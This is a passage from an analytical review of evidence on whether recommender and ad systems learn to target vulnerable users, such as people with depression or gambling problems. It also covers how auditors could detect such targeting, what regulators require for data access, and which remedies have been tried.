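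The Facebook model scored 0.69, about as well as screening questionnaires do when they are compared with medical records. Among people who had written enough, using only the last six months of posts raised the score to 0.72. About three months before the diagnosis, it was 0.62.

These results came from what people wrote, but a feed's log mainly records what they watched and when. The model scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, when it used only posting times, and 0.59 when it used the length and frequency of posts.

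Posts also reveal physical illness. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) studied 999 patients and 21 disease categories. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographic data for 18 of the categories, including diabetes.

### What phones record

Phones also record behaviour other than writing. In *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025) spent 15 days tracking 557 adults, most of whom had received mental health treatment at some point. An app logged 27 measures, such as time at home, walking and screen unlocks, and the researchers compared these with answers to a questionnaire about six broad groups of symptoms. The correlation between the combined measures and each group ranged from 0.28 for disordered thinking to 0.42 for detachment, which includes social withdrawal.

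A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in symptoms between people. Part of that correlation is probably due to chance, because 27 measures unrelated to symptoms would produce a correlation of roughly 0.2 when fitted to a sample of this size.

Several of the signs were common to more than one condition. People with more symptoms of any kind tended to go to bed later, stay at home more and walk less. A system that responded to late nights could therefore reach people with many conditions, as well as shift workers and new parents.

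*Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* reports results for students whose data was not used in training. Models using only sensor data had an AUC of 0.71 for depression. Adding the students' recent answers to short surveys raised it to 0.80, but a platform would not normally have those answers.

Some studies report much better results. The systematic review *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* includes one that was 91% accurate at identifying people with significant depressive symptoms. However, according to another review, *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, the median study in this field has about 60 participants, and only 2% of studies test their models on an independent group.

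*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* describes models that used phone and smartwatch data to predict how depressed people felt at a given moment. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions, generally with at least two hours of data. Beating chance is a low bar, but the result suggests that temporary low moods can be detectable, as well as lasting illness.

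### Why a poor diagnosis can still pay

An AUC of about 0.7 is far too low to diagnose a rare condition. Suppose a condition affects 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 users, and a model separates them from other users as well as Eichstaedt's model separated depressed patients from the rest. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 10% of unaffected users will flag about 28% of affected ones. The share of flagged people who have the condition is then

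280 / (280 + 9,900) = 2.8%.

The model misses 720 of the 1,000 people who have the condition, and 97% of the people it flags do not have it. If the base rate were 17%, as in the hospital sample, about 36% of the people flagged at the same cut-off would have the condition.

A ranker can profit from these predictions anyway. Suppose affected people click on a gambling ad 12% of the time and others 1% of the time, while everyone clicks on a rival ad 1.2% of the time. For every hundred people flagged wrongly, showing the gambling ad instead of the rival loses 0.2 clicks. For every hundred flagged correctly, it gains 10.8. If each flagged person sees the gambling ad once, the platform gains

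280 × 0.108 − 9,900 × 0.002 = 10.4 clicks.

Showing the gambling ad to everyone else would lose about 100 clicks, so the recommender shows them the rival ad. Affected people are then 2.8 times as likely as others to see the gambling ad, although nearly everyone who sees it is unaffected.

The gain is modest. Flagged users click on the gambling ad only 1.3% of the time on average, so the gain would disappear if the competing ad had the same click rate as the running-shoe ad in the earlier example.

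### Predicting signs of a diagnosis instead of the diagnosis

Few researchers have access to medical records, so many treat online signs of a condition as if they were diagnoses. They might count everyone who joins a depression forum, or who writes "I have depression", as depressed. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested this shortcut for schizophrenia. They trained three models on such signs and a fourth on posts by diagnosed patients, then tried all four on a separate group of patients and healthy people.

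| Whom the model learned to recognize | AUC on similar data | AUC on the separate patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia organization on Twitter | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who tweeted that they had a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| The same, after clinicians removed doubtful cases | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients with a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on the organization's followers did best on data from followers and worst on data from patients. Those followers probably included carers, campaigners and professionals, and the model had learned the vocabulary of people who discuss mental health. It wrongly flagged one healthy person whose posts mentioned a "mental screenshot" of some notes.

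The exact scores are unreliable because the separate group contained only 20 patients and nine healthy people. The three models that failed were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, which may explain part of their failure.

*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticizes studies that still use this shortcut, and adds that even people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with clinical interviews. Eichstaedt and colleagues avoided the shortcut by using medical records, although these omit people with undiagnosed depression.

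The critique weakens the evidence that platforms could identify ill people, but it doesn't show that a recommender would fail to predict clicks, which doesn't require a diagnosis. If a patient and the patient's sister both click on posts about schizophrenia, an engagement optimizer can show both of them more without distinguishing between them.

### Compulsive use in the logs

Compulsive use of an app should be easier for a platform to detect than depression, because the behaviour takes place on the platform. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Goetz Davis, 2019), a study by three Facebook researchers, combined survey answers from 20,505 American users with the company's logs. It counted use as problematic if people reported both serious harm, for example to their sleep or relationships, and either little control over their use or strong worry about missing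 posts. By this broad definition, at most 3.1% of American users' Facebook use was problematic.

Facebook users with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on the site than comparable users without it, and a larger share of their sessions fell between midnight and 4 a.m. They were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts, yet they rated their time on Facebook as more valuable. The difference in time spent was 0.28 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily on this measure. If usage follows a bell curve, a person with problematic use would spend more time on the site than a person without it in only 58% of random pairs.

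Results from TikTok logs are similar. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,590 users and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted, based on a standard questionnaire or their self-description. Of the 107 people who then donated usable logs, 39 were in this group. These 39 watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least addicted group, and did more of their watching at night. A model that used four measures of viewing identified only 46% of the highly likely group, and a third of the people it flagged belonged to other groups.

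Yang and colleagues note that platforms have richer data than the study had. But clinicians define addiction by the harm it does, not by hours of use, and a viewing log may contain no record of a lost job or a failed exam.

These studies also suggest that late-night use is a much weaker proxy than in the invented gambling example, where 60% of people at risk and 5% of others stayed up late. In the Facebook study, the groups' late-night shares differed by only 0.16 standard deviations. If such habits follow a bell curve and 5% of ordinary users count as late-night users, only 7% of those with problematic use would too. The largest difference in the TikTok study, 0.46 standard deviations, would raise that to 12%. If people with a gambling problem differed this little from others, the gambling ad would lose to the running-shoe ad among late-night users too, so a real system would have to combine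 many weak signals.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for addiction in viewing logs without a survey. They used an economic theory in which past consumption of an addictive good makes further consumption more rewarding. For each video in a session, they fitted the equation

preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

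where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of the time spent on earlier ones. They estimated preference by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the user watched. The number a measures the initial appeal of watching, b how quickly it wears off, and w how much earlier watching adds to it. Xu and colleagues treat w as the strength of addiction.

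They found a positive w in both short-video datasets, which covered 10,000 and 1,411 users. They estimated that the appeal of watching peaked after 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 minutes in the second. They found almost no such pattern in data from a shopping site.

A positive w does not prove addiction. Someone with a free evening may watch several videos in a row to the end, and so may someone whose feed is getting better at matching her tastes. The equation also has watch time on both sides, because the share of a video that someone watches is part of the preference score. The discount is so steep that a single video accounts for about 90% of the weight in T, so T is a poor measure of accumulated habit. Xu and colleagues did not compare w with the same users' answers to an addiction questionnaire.

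They also conclude that younger users are more prone to addiction. But their figures show each age group's share of the users with a positive w, which cannot support the claim without the group's share of all users.

The study shows that a platform could calculate a number like w for each user from logs it already keeps. If later work found that the number tracked real addiction, the platform could use it to protect people or to keep them watching. Xu and colleagues mainly want to reduce addiction, but they add that the same mechanisms could help a company retain users "without reaching the threshold of burnout."

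### What platforms have recorded and named

Platforms sometimes have much more direct health information. In the panel of American Facebook users, Ali and colleagues found that advertisers had selected audiences using 6,028 interests, including "Fibromyalgia awareness" and "Multiple sclerosis awareness". Facebook deliberately named these categories and offered them to advertisers, but its software inferred which users belonged to them. The categories reflect interest in an illness, so they may include relatives and campaigners, as with the followers in the schizophrenia study.

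Meta announced in November 2021, as the panel was starting, that it would withdraw ad-targeting options about health causes from January 2022. Withdrawing a label doesn't delete the behaviour data the software used to infer it, and ad delivery can still learn from that data.

Other companies have passed health information to Meta, often through tracking code in their websites and apps. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had given Facebook its customers' email addresses and disclosed that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. In August 2025, a jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California privacy law by collecting data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. Meta disputed the verdict.

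In both cases, people decided to share the data or to install the code that shared it. A system learns from such data when a platform uses it to build a lookalike audience, which could include someone who has never told anyone about her depression.

The leaked 2017 Facebook document about teenagers who felt "worthless" describes deliberate profiling. According to Strümke and colleagues, who rely on press reports, it outlined how Facebook could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost" and showed that the company was interested in helping advertisers reach teenagers thinking about body confidence or losing weight. Facebook replied at the time that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state and had never used the analysis to target ads. Strümke and colleagues give no figures for how accurate the models were.

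### From inferring a condition to using it

Published accuracy scores may not reflect what a recommender learns. Researchers trained their models on labels showing which people were depressed, whereas a recommender receives no such labels and can learn about depression only through its effect on what people click and watch. But a large platform has years of behaviour data from hundreds of millions of people, while most of these studies had weeks or months of data from a few hundred.

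Even if a health condition can be inferred from a behaviour log, a model trained on that log may not represent the condition, because recent watch time may predict the next response well enough. A representation of depression would become useful if it helped predict many kinds of response, such as those to sad videos, sleep aids and late-night shopping. Researchers can look for such a representation by probing the model's internal values.

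A model could also represent a condition without using it to choose harmful items. Its stored profile of a user might reflect her depression, but the ranker might use that part of the profile only to predict when she will open the app. A model could also choose harmful items without representing the condition, since the ranker in the calculation with the flagged users can do this using only a score that tracks clicks.

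None of these studies of posts, phone data and viewing logs tried to predict gambling problems or vulnerability to scams, so there is little evidence that either can even be inferred from behaviour data.

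## How learned targeting could be detected

Studies of posts, phone data and viewing logs show what behaviour can reveal about health, but not what a recommender does with that information. To learn this, an auditor has to examine the recommender itself or compare feeds in a way that separates the system's influence from the user's. In 2023, Strümke and colleagues proposed four questions for such an audit: whether the data contain information about a vulnerability, whether the system treats vulnerable people differently, whether it represents the vulnerability internally, and whether it gives weight to behaviour linked to the vulnerability. They did not test these proposals because no suitable data set existed.

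### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor can check whether the data contain information about a condition by listing its known symptoms and looking for records that would reflect them. Depression can disturb sleep and reduce physical activity, so a log with times and locations could reveal it. This check requires only a description of the data. A stricter check, used in the studies of Facebook posts, is to train a model to predict diagnoses. It requires the log itself and the diagnoses of some users. Success shows only that a recommender could use the information, and failure doesn't rule this out, because a larger recommender with years of data might still find a pattern that the model missed.

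The most direct way to test whether a recommender treats vulnerable people differently is to run it on the records of people with and without a vulnerability and compare the scores it gives them. The auditor must be able to query the model and know who is vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues give the example of an ad model that predicts who will buy something. They consider the model likely to exploit low impulse control if it picks out significantly more people with that trait than without it. Rival bids and the advertiser's choice of audience can't explain such a difference, because the auditor reads the predictions before any auction takes place. But people with low impulse control may shop online more often, and the model may score every frequent shopper highly, so the auditor has to compare people who shop equally often.

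Strümke and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to detect the vulnerability and checking how often the recommender picks out the same people. The two models may agree only because both are responding to something else, such as youth. The detector also makes mistakes, and if the vulnerability is rare, most of the people it flags won't have it.

An auditor with access to the model and typical inputs can measure how much its predictions depend on behaviour linked to a vulnerability, without needing users' diagnoses. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, and a psychologist then judges whether the important inputs are signs of a vulnerability. In the invented gambling example, changing a user's record from late-night to daytime use would lower the predicted click rate from 2.19% to 1.05%, so late-night use would rank as important. The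 auditor still couldn't tell whether the at-risk minority accounted for the difference or whether late-night users in general were more likely to click betting ads.

Importance scores can also miss a vulnerability. If two habits carry the same information, a tool may split the importance between them, so that each looks minor. Detection is harder in newer systems, because a model that takes thousands of past clicks as input may have no single input for late-night use.

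### What a probe can find inside a model

A neural network converts its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, before it makes a prediction. Concept probing tests whether a user's trait, such as a gambling problem, can be predicted from these activations. The auditor runs the records of people with and without the problem through the network, saves the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The auditor therefore needs access to the network's activations and records labelled by whether each person has the problem.

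The auditor must test the probe on people who were not in its training data. If the network describes each user with 1,000 numbers and the auditor trains a linear probe on only 200 people, the probe can almost always separate the groups in that training data perfectly, even if the auditor assigned people to them at random.

A late layer of the network can represent the vulnerability even if the model does not use it to rank ads. Strümke and colleagues argue that the auditor can assume that the model uses a vulnerability represented there, but the model may use it only to predict when someone will next open the app. If the part that ranks betting ads does not use this information, deleting it would not change which betting ads people see.

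A probe may succeed even on an untrained network, because random weights do not necessarily destroy the information in the input. The auditor should therefore run the same probe on the raw log and on an untrained copy of the network to see whether training made the vulnerability easier to detect.

To show that the model uses a representation, the auditor has to change that representation and see whether the predictions change. For example, they could remove the component of each profile that the probe relied on and score the betting ads again. If the scores fell for people with a gambling problem but not for equally keen bettors without one, the ranking must have depended on something in that component. It could still have depended on a close correlate of problem gambling, such as debt or sleeplessness, so the auditor would also have to remove each correlate separately and compare the results.

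If the probe finds nothing, the network may still encode the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect, or the ranking may rely on watch time alone.

### Bots that replay a real history

Even inspecting the whole model does not show what users would have chosen without it. Scripted test accounts, such as those of Jamie and colleagues, hold behaviour constant, but that behaviour may not resemble any real person's. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) instead used automated accounts given the viewing histories of real people.

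They drew on the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and chose 125 users, 93 of whom had watched a lot of far-right news. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched. Of the other three, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

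The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had chosen. After adjusting for viewing history, Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.016 to 0.047, on a scale where the standard deviation was 0.08. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Real users who had watched several such videos in quick succession also later watched more of them than the bots did. The researchers concluded that these bursts reflected a change in the users' tastes, not an overreaction by YouTube.

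In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The researchers attributed most partisan viewing to the users' own preferences. The study did not cover phones, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

This way of dividing responsibility can mistake compulsion for preference when the user is vulnerable. Suppose one of 15 recommended videos is about betting. A bot that picks at random will choose it about 7% of the time, while a man who cannot stop betting may choose it every time. The method would attribute the difference to his preference, although the recommender offered the video and compulsion made him click. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the history that the bots replay.

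Researchers could adapt the method by having bots replay the watch histories of people with a gambling problem and of people without one who watch just as many betting videos. If all the bots then followed the same rule, but the bots with problem gamblers' histories received more betting videos, YouTube would be responding to more than visible interest in betting.

### Feeds with and without ranking

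Researchers can also isolate the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten from the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Each participant judged tweets from both sets in a mixed order, so the study compared the two feeds within each person rather than between people randomly assigned to different feeds.

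The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the unranked ones, and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the unranked political tweets (−0.18). Their deliberate preferences therefore cannot fully explain what the ranking selected. The ranking system also influences the unranked feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

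A randomized trial on X found that this influence can last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they still saw posts from accounts they had followed after they switched away.

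A trial that only turns ranking off can underestimate what ranking has done. If a ranked feed led someone with anorexia to follow dieting accounts, a chronological feed would keep showing her their posts. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction, but their sample was too small to test reliably whether effects differed between groups of users.

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that replaced the personalized feeds of two million randomly chosen users with random posts. Another six million users kept the usual ranking. Over a month, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw (those attacking India's Muslim minority) by 27% and their time on the platform by 35%.

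The number of toxic posts that people shared fell by only 20%, because they became more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra concludes that existing tastes largely drive users' behaviour. But personalization accounted for most of the difference between users in how many toxic posts they saw. Under the usual ranking, users with the most previous exposure to toxic posts saw 38 in a month, and those with the least saw 10. With random posts, the numbers were about 19 and 13, so the gap shrank from 28 posts to 6. This was partly because the most exposed group viewed 23% fewer posts overall, which alone would have reduced the number of toxic posts they saw from 38 to 29.

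The two findings are compatible, because a person's tastes may determine how they respond to a post while the recommender determines how often they see such posts. That frequency may matter a great deal for someone trying to stop gambling.

In the EU, the largest platforms have to offer a feed that does not use profiling, so researchers could run similar trials there. The European Data Protection Board advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while that option is active. If platforms complied, they would also stop learning more about the people in the unprofiled group during the trial.

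### Changing one input

A platform can test a single signal by changing it for randomly chosen users and leaving the rest of the ranking alone. Switching off all personalization does not show which signal caused a difference.

In spring 2022, a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users tested short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until each user had been shown one of the videos. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week it ran, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

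Luo and colleagues argue that people's reactions to the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. It then recommended more celebrity entertainment, even after the bonus had ended. An audit that stopped with the campaign would have missed this later effect. The result also shows that a test can harm the people it is meant to protect if some of the users awake at 3 a.m. are struggling to put the phone down.

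A platform could look for learned targeting by withholding the time of day from the model that scores gambling ads. If people with a gambling problem then received fewer of these ads while other people received about as many as before, the model must have been using their late-night activity. No change would be harder to interpret, because the model might infer the same information from other habits.

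### How many people a study needs

Researchers could use any of these designs to study vulnerability, but only if the sample includes enough vulnerable people. If 1% of users have a gambling problem, 1,000 randomly chosen accounts will include about ten of them. Suppose 5% of ordinary users see a certain casino ad during the study and 7.5% of people with a gambling problem do. The chance that none of the ten sees it is 46%, compared with 60% if they were no more likely than anyone else to see it, so a study of this size could hardly distinguish the two cases.

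The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who see the ad. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 7.5% and 5%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0694 + 0.0475) / 0.000625 ≈ 1,470.

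Finding 1,470 people with a gambling problem would take about 147,000 random accounts. That sample would also include far more than 1,470 people without a problem, and using all of them for comparison would reduce the requirement to about 880 people with a problem, or 88,000 accounts. That is still hundreds of times the size of the panel of 132 Facebook users.

Strong targeting would be much easier to detect. In the invented gambling example, 60% of people at risk and 5% of others saw the ad. Under the formula, a study would need fewer than ten people per group to detect a difference that large, although the formula is only a rough guide for such small numbers. A small study could therefore rule out extreme targeting but miss a moderate difference that affects many thousands of people on a large platform.

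Questionnaires don't solve this, because they produce too many false alarms. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 90% of people with a gambling problem and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag nine who have a gambling problem and about 50 who don't. Only 15% of the flagged group would have a gambling problem, so the group's exposure would be 5.4% instead of 7.5%. Detecting the remaining difference from other users would take more than 50,000 flagged people.

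Researchers can avoid most of these false alarms by recruiting through clinics and treatment services. But people in treatment may have blocked betting ads, closed accounts or searched for help, and each of these can change what they see. They may also have more severe problems than people who have never sought treatment. The comparison group's betting should therefore match the patients' betting before treatment.

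Platforms have enough users to study people with uncommon conditions. If a condition affects 1% of the population, Kalra's random-feed group would include about 20,000 people with it, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' sample would include about 50. But platforms generally do not know which users have the condition.

### The privacy cost of labels

Labelling vulnerable people to protect them creates a list that someone could use to exploit them. Strümke and colleagues consider such data sets too risky to create and suggest generating artificial records from psychological descriptions of each condition. Researchers could use these records to test whether a model responds to known symptoms, but not to discover a proxy for vulnerability that nobody has thought of, because the records would contain only the habits researchers had put into them.

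Strümke and colleagues are more willing to accept models that detect vulnerabilities, although training them also requires sensitive data. They argue that it would be riskier to leave accidental detection unexamined. They leave open who should build such detectors and whether it is safe to share them. They do not want platforms to ask all users about their mental health.

Data donation keeps diagnoses away from the platform, because patients send their viewing records to researchers. Comparing model scores is harder, since either the platform must receive the diagnoses or the researchers must receive the scores. It is safer for the platform to release the scores of people who consent, while the researchers keep the diagnoses. The study should also include healthy volunteers, so that taking part does not reveal that someone is ill.

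### Detecting steering from behaviour alone

An audit would need fewer diagnoses if steering could be detected from a person's behaviour. George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper. They studied the bandit and go/no-go games that Dezfouli and colleagues used, in which a trained adversary decides when to give rewards or show symbols. They fitted a neural network with only four internal values to people's choices.

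Repeating the same event in such a network eventually leads to a stable state, called a fixed point. In the bandit game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are log-odds, the tendency to favour one option rose from 44% to 75%, so players who repeatedly got no reward no longer moved away from that option. A player's fixed point before manipulation predicted their susceptibility (r = −0.60), accounting for 36% of the variation in susceptibility between players.

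George and colleagues suggest fitting the small network to each user's log and raising an alarm if the fixed point moves outside the normal range. This would be difficult on a real feed, which offers far more than two choices and has already influenced almost everyone whose data could define the normal range. The alarm would also not identify a cause, because someone who developed a gambling problem independently of the platform might show the same change.

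Part of the shift may reflect the adversary's timing rather than a change in the player. Dezfouli's adversary often withheld rewards once players had settled on its target, so players in those records would often go unrewarded and then choose the target again out of habit. A score that predicts which users are easy to steer could also help a company target those users as well as protect them.

### When the platform knows the test

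Regulators have begun to treat measures of exposure to harmful content as evidence that a platform complies with safety rules. A platform that knows how exposure is measured can improve its score without reducing harm. For example, it can show the same harmful post in a form that the auditor's software rates as safer, a method studied in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026).

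Suppose a harmful video scores 0.85 with one caption and 0.10 with another, and the regulator allows an average score of 0.20. A platform could show nothing but the second version and pass, although every video in the feed was harmful. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give all of them the highest score in the group. If every harmful group scores at least α, then

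share of harmful items ≤ average score / α.

With α at 0.85, at most 23.5% (0.20 / 0.85) of the items shown by a platform that passes can be harmful. In 500 simulated catalogues, a platform that maximized its own benefit showed 100% harmful items under the simple measure and 11.6% under the corrected one.

Burnat and Davidson did not test a real platform. Their guarantee also depends on the auditor's software and groupings. If the highest-scoring version of one harmful post scores only 0.05, the upper limit becomes 400%, which guarantees nothing. If the auditor mistakes one harmful item for a harmless one, the platform can show that item to everyone.

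The remedy does not help when harmful items are concentrated among vulnerable people, because the measure is an average over the audited population. If harmful items fill 20% of the feed for the 1% of users who are at risk and 0.3% for everyone else, the average is only about 0.5%. Detecting the difference would require a separate score for the people at risk, and therefore some way to identify them.

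### Access to platform data in practice

Outsiders have lost some of their research tools. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether the protections Meta agreed to for American teenagers in August 2026 are working.

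Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and sends the request to the platform. A separate provision covers public data, but that data does not show which posts a feed delivered to a particular person.

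In conference notes titled *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that about 25 services were subject to the rules by September 2026 and calls the access provision helpful but imperfect. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of designated services in August, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

The law does not define "data." Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering mainly aggregated, anonymized and predefined data sets. Researchers could not use totals by age or country to link a patient's diagnosis to the ads that patient saw. A platform could also dispute whether its predicted click rates count as data, although an auditor would need them to compare vulnerable people with others.

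Compliance has been slow. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Even with full access, researchers studying learned targeting would still have to recruit people with known conditions who agreed to let them link the records.

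### What each design can exclude

To demonstrate learned targeting, a study has to rule out other explanations for unequal exposure, such as the advertiser's choices, auction prices and users seeking out the content themselves. If it can also turn off learned prediction for some users, it can measure how much of the difference in exposure remains. The entries for test accounts, replay bots and unranked feeds concern ordinary posts, which involve no advertiser or auction.

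| Design | Advertiser's choice | Auction prices | User's own seeking | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads with default targeting, recorded by a panel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paired ads | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scripted test accounts | Yes | Yes | Only if the script avoids the topic itself | No |
| Bots that replay real histories | Yes | Yes | Only after the bots diverge | No |
| Random assignment to ranked or unranked feeds | Yes | Yes | Partly, because ranking also responds to seeking | Yes, in the unranked group |
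| Platform test that removes one input | Yes | Yes, if few users are in the test | Yes, if the input does not itself record seeking | Only the part that relies on that input |
| Model scores for vulnerable and other people | Yes | Yes | Only if both groups have shown the same interest | No, because the scores are the predictions |

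## Changing objectives, ranking and ad delivery to prevent it

A platform that finds its system has learned to target users' vulnerabilities could change the data the system uses, the goal it optimizes, the items it may show, or the limits on who sees an ad. Some of these remedies have been tested on live platforms and others only in simulations. None of the live tests showed whether vulnerable people in particular were better off.

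### Deleting a field leaves its proxies

In the invented gambling example, the platform has no sensitive field to delete because it never recorded who was at risk. It could delete late-night use once an auditor had identified it as a proxy. But suppose the platform also records who checks betting odds several times a day, which half of the people at risk and 2% of others do. Using both records, it ranks the gambling ad above the running-shoe ad for anyone with either habit, so the gambling ad reaches 80% of the people at risk and 6.9% of others. Without late-night use, the ad reaches only the people who check odds, whose predicted click rate is 3.2%, but they still include half of the people at risk.

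Deleting the field therefore keeps the ad from 300 of the 1,000 people at risk. But people at risk are now 25 times as likely as others to see the ad, up from about 12 times, because the remaining proxy is more specific. Newer models that take raw click histories as input may have no such field to delete.

After its 2019 civil-rights settlement, Facebook tried something similar by offering advertisers of jobs, housing and credit a version of lookalike audiences built without using sex or age. Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found these audiences were still demographically biased.

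### Asking people what they want

A platform can also rank items by whether users say they are worth seeing, rather than by engagement alone. It surveys a sample of users, trains a model to predict their answers, and uses the predictions in every user's ranking. In a 2023 study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility towards political opponents, but may have reinforced echo chambers.

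Whether surveys would protect a vulnerable minority depends on whom the platform asks. Suppose 10% of people at risk and 30% of others would call the gambling ad worth seeing, while 30% of everyone would say so of the shoe ad. If the platform surveys everyone who sees the gambling ad, 27.8% of late-night users approve of it, because 89% of them are not at risk. Multiplying predicted clicks by predicted approval gives

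gambling ad: 2.19% × 27.8% = 0.61%

shoe ad: 1.5% × 30% = 0.45%

so late-night users still get the gambling ad. If the platform surveys only people who clicked, the result changes. People at risk produce 59% of the late-night clicks on the gambling ad, so approval among clickers is only 18%. The ad's score falls to 0.40%, and the shoe ad wins.

The survey protects people at risk only if they say that they regret clicking. If they approved of the gambling ad as often as everyone else, it would not protect them at all. In the 2019 Facebook survey, people with problematic use rated their time on the site as more valuable than other users did. Someone with an eating disorder may likewise sincerely ask for dieting advice.

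### Capping a category

A cap limits how much of a user's feed one category of items can fill, however strongly the user responds to those items. It protects the most exposed people without requiring the platform to identify them. In the invented example about depression, sad videos filled 45% of the feed for users who lingered on them. A 20% cap would lower the average share from 27% to 17% for depressed users and from 18% to 15.5% for everyone else. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 9 percentage points to 1.5.

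The cap depends on software that recognizes the category. In Meta's study of teenagers, the tools missed 98.5% of possibly unsuitable posts. With tools like those, a feed made up entirely of such posts would appear to contain only 1.5%, and the cap would never take effect. A purpose-built detector should do better. But recovery posts about eating disorders often contain harmful material too, so a strict cap would also remove some of the support people were looking for.

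A platform can instead exclude a category for users who ask. The exclusion has to be a fixed rule. If a request only lowers the category's score, as "not interested" buttons may do, later viewing could cancel out the reduction. This doesn't help people who don't ask, including those who want the harmful content.

Such limits can lower average exposure without helping the most exposed users. Meta reports, for example, that teenagers on Instagram saw half as much age-restricted content, but the most exposed teenagers could have seen as much as before.

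### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A remedy can fail because the recommender learns from people's reactions to it. In the 2022 field experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed, a Chinese platform's celebrity clips urging viewers to go to bed raised late-night use by 14.75%. The clips were a tiny change to a feed of about 400 videos a day, since the platform stopped promoting them to a user once one had appeared. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

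Total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign and then returned to normal, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder raised late-night use by 93%. But they calculated this percentage from average use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign, so the increase relative to the night users' own habits was probably much smaller.

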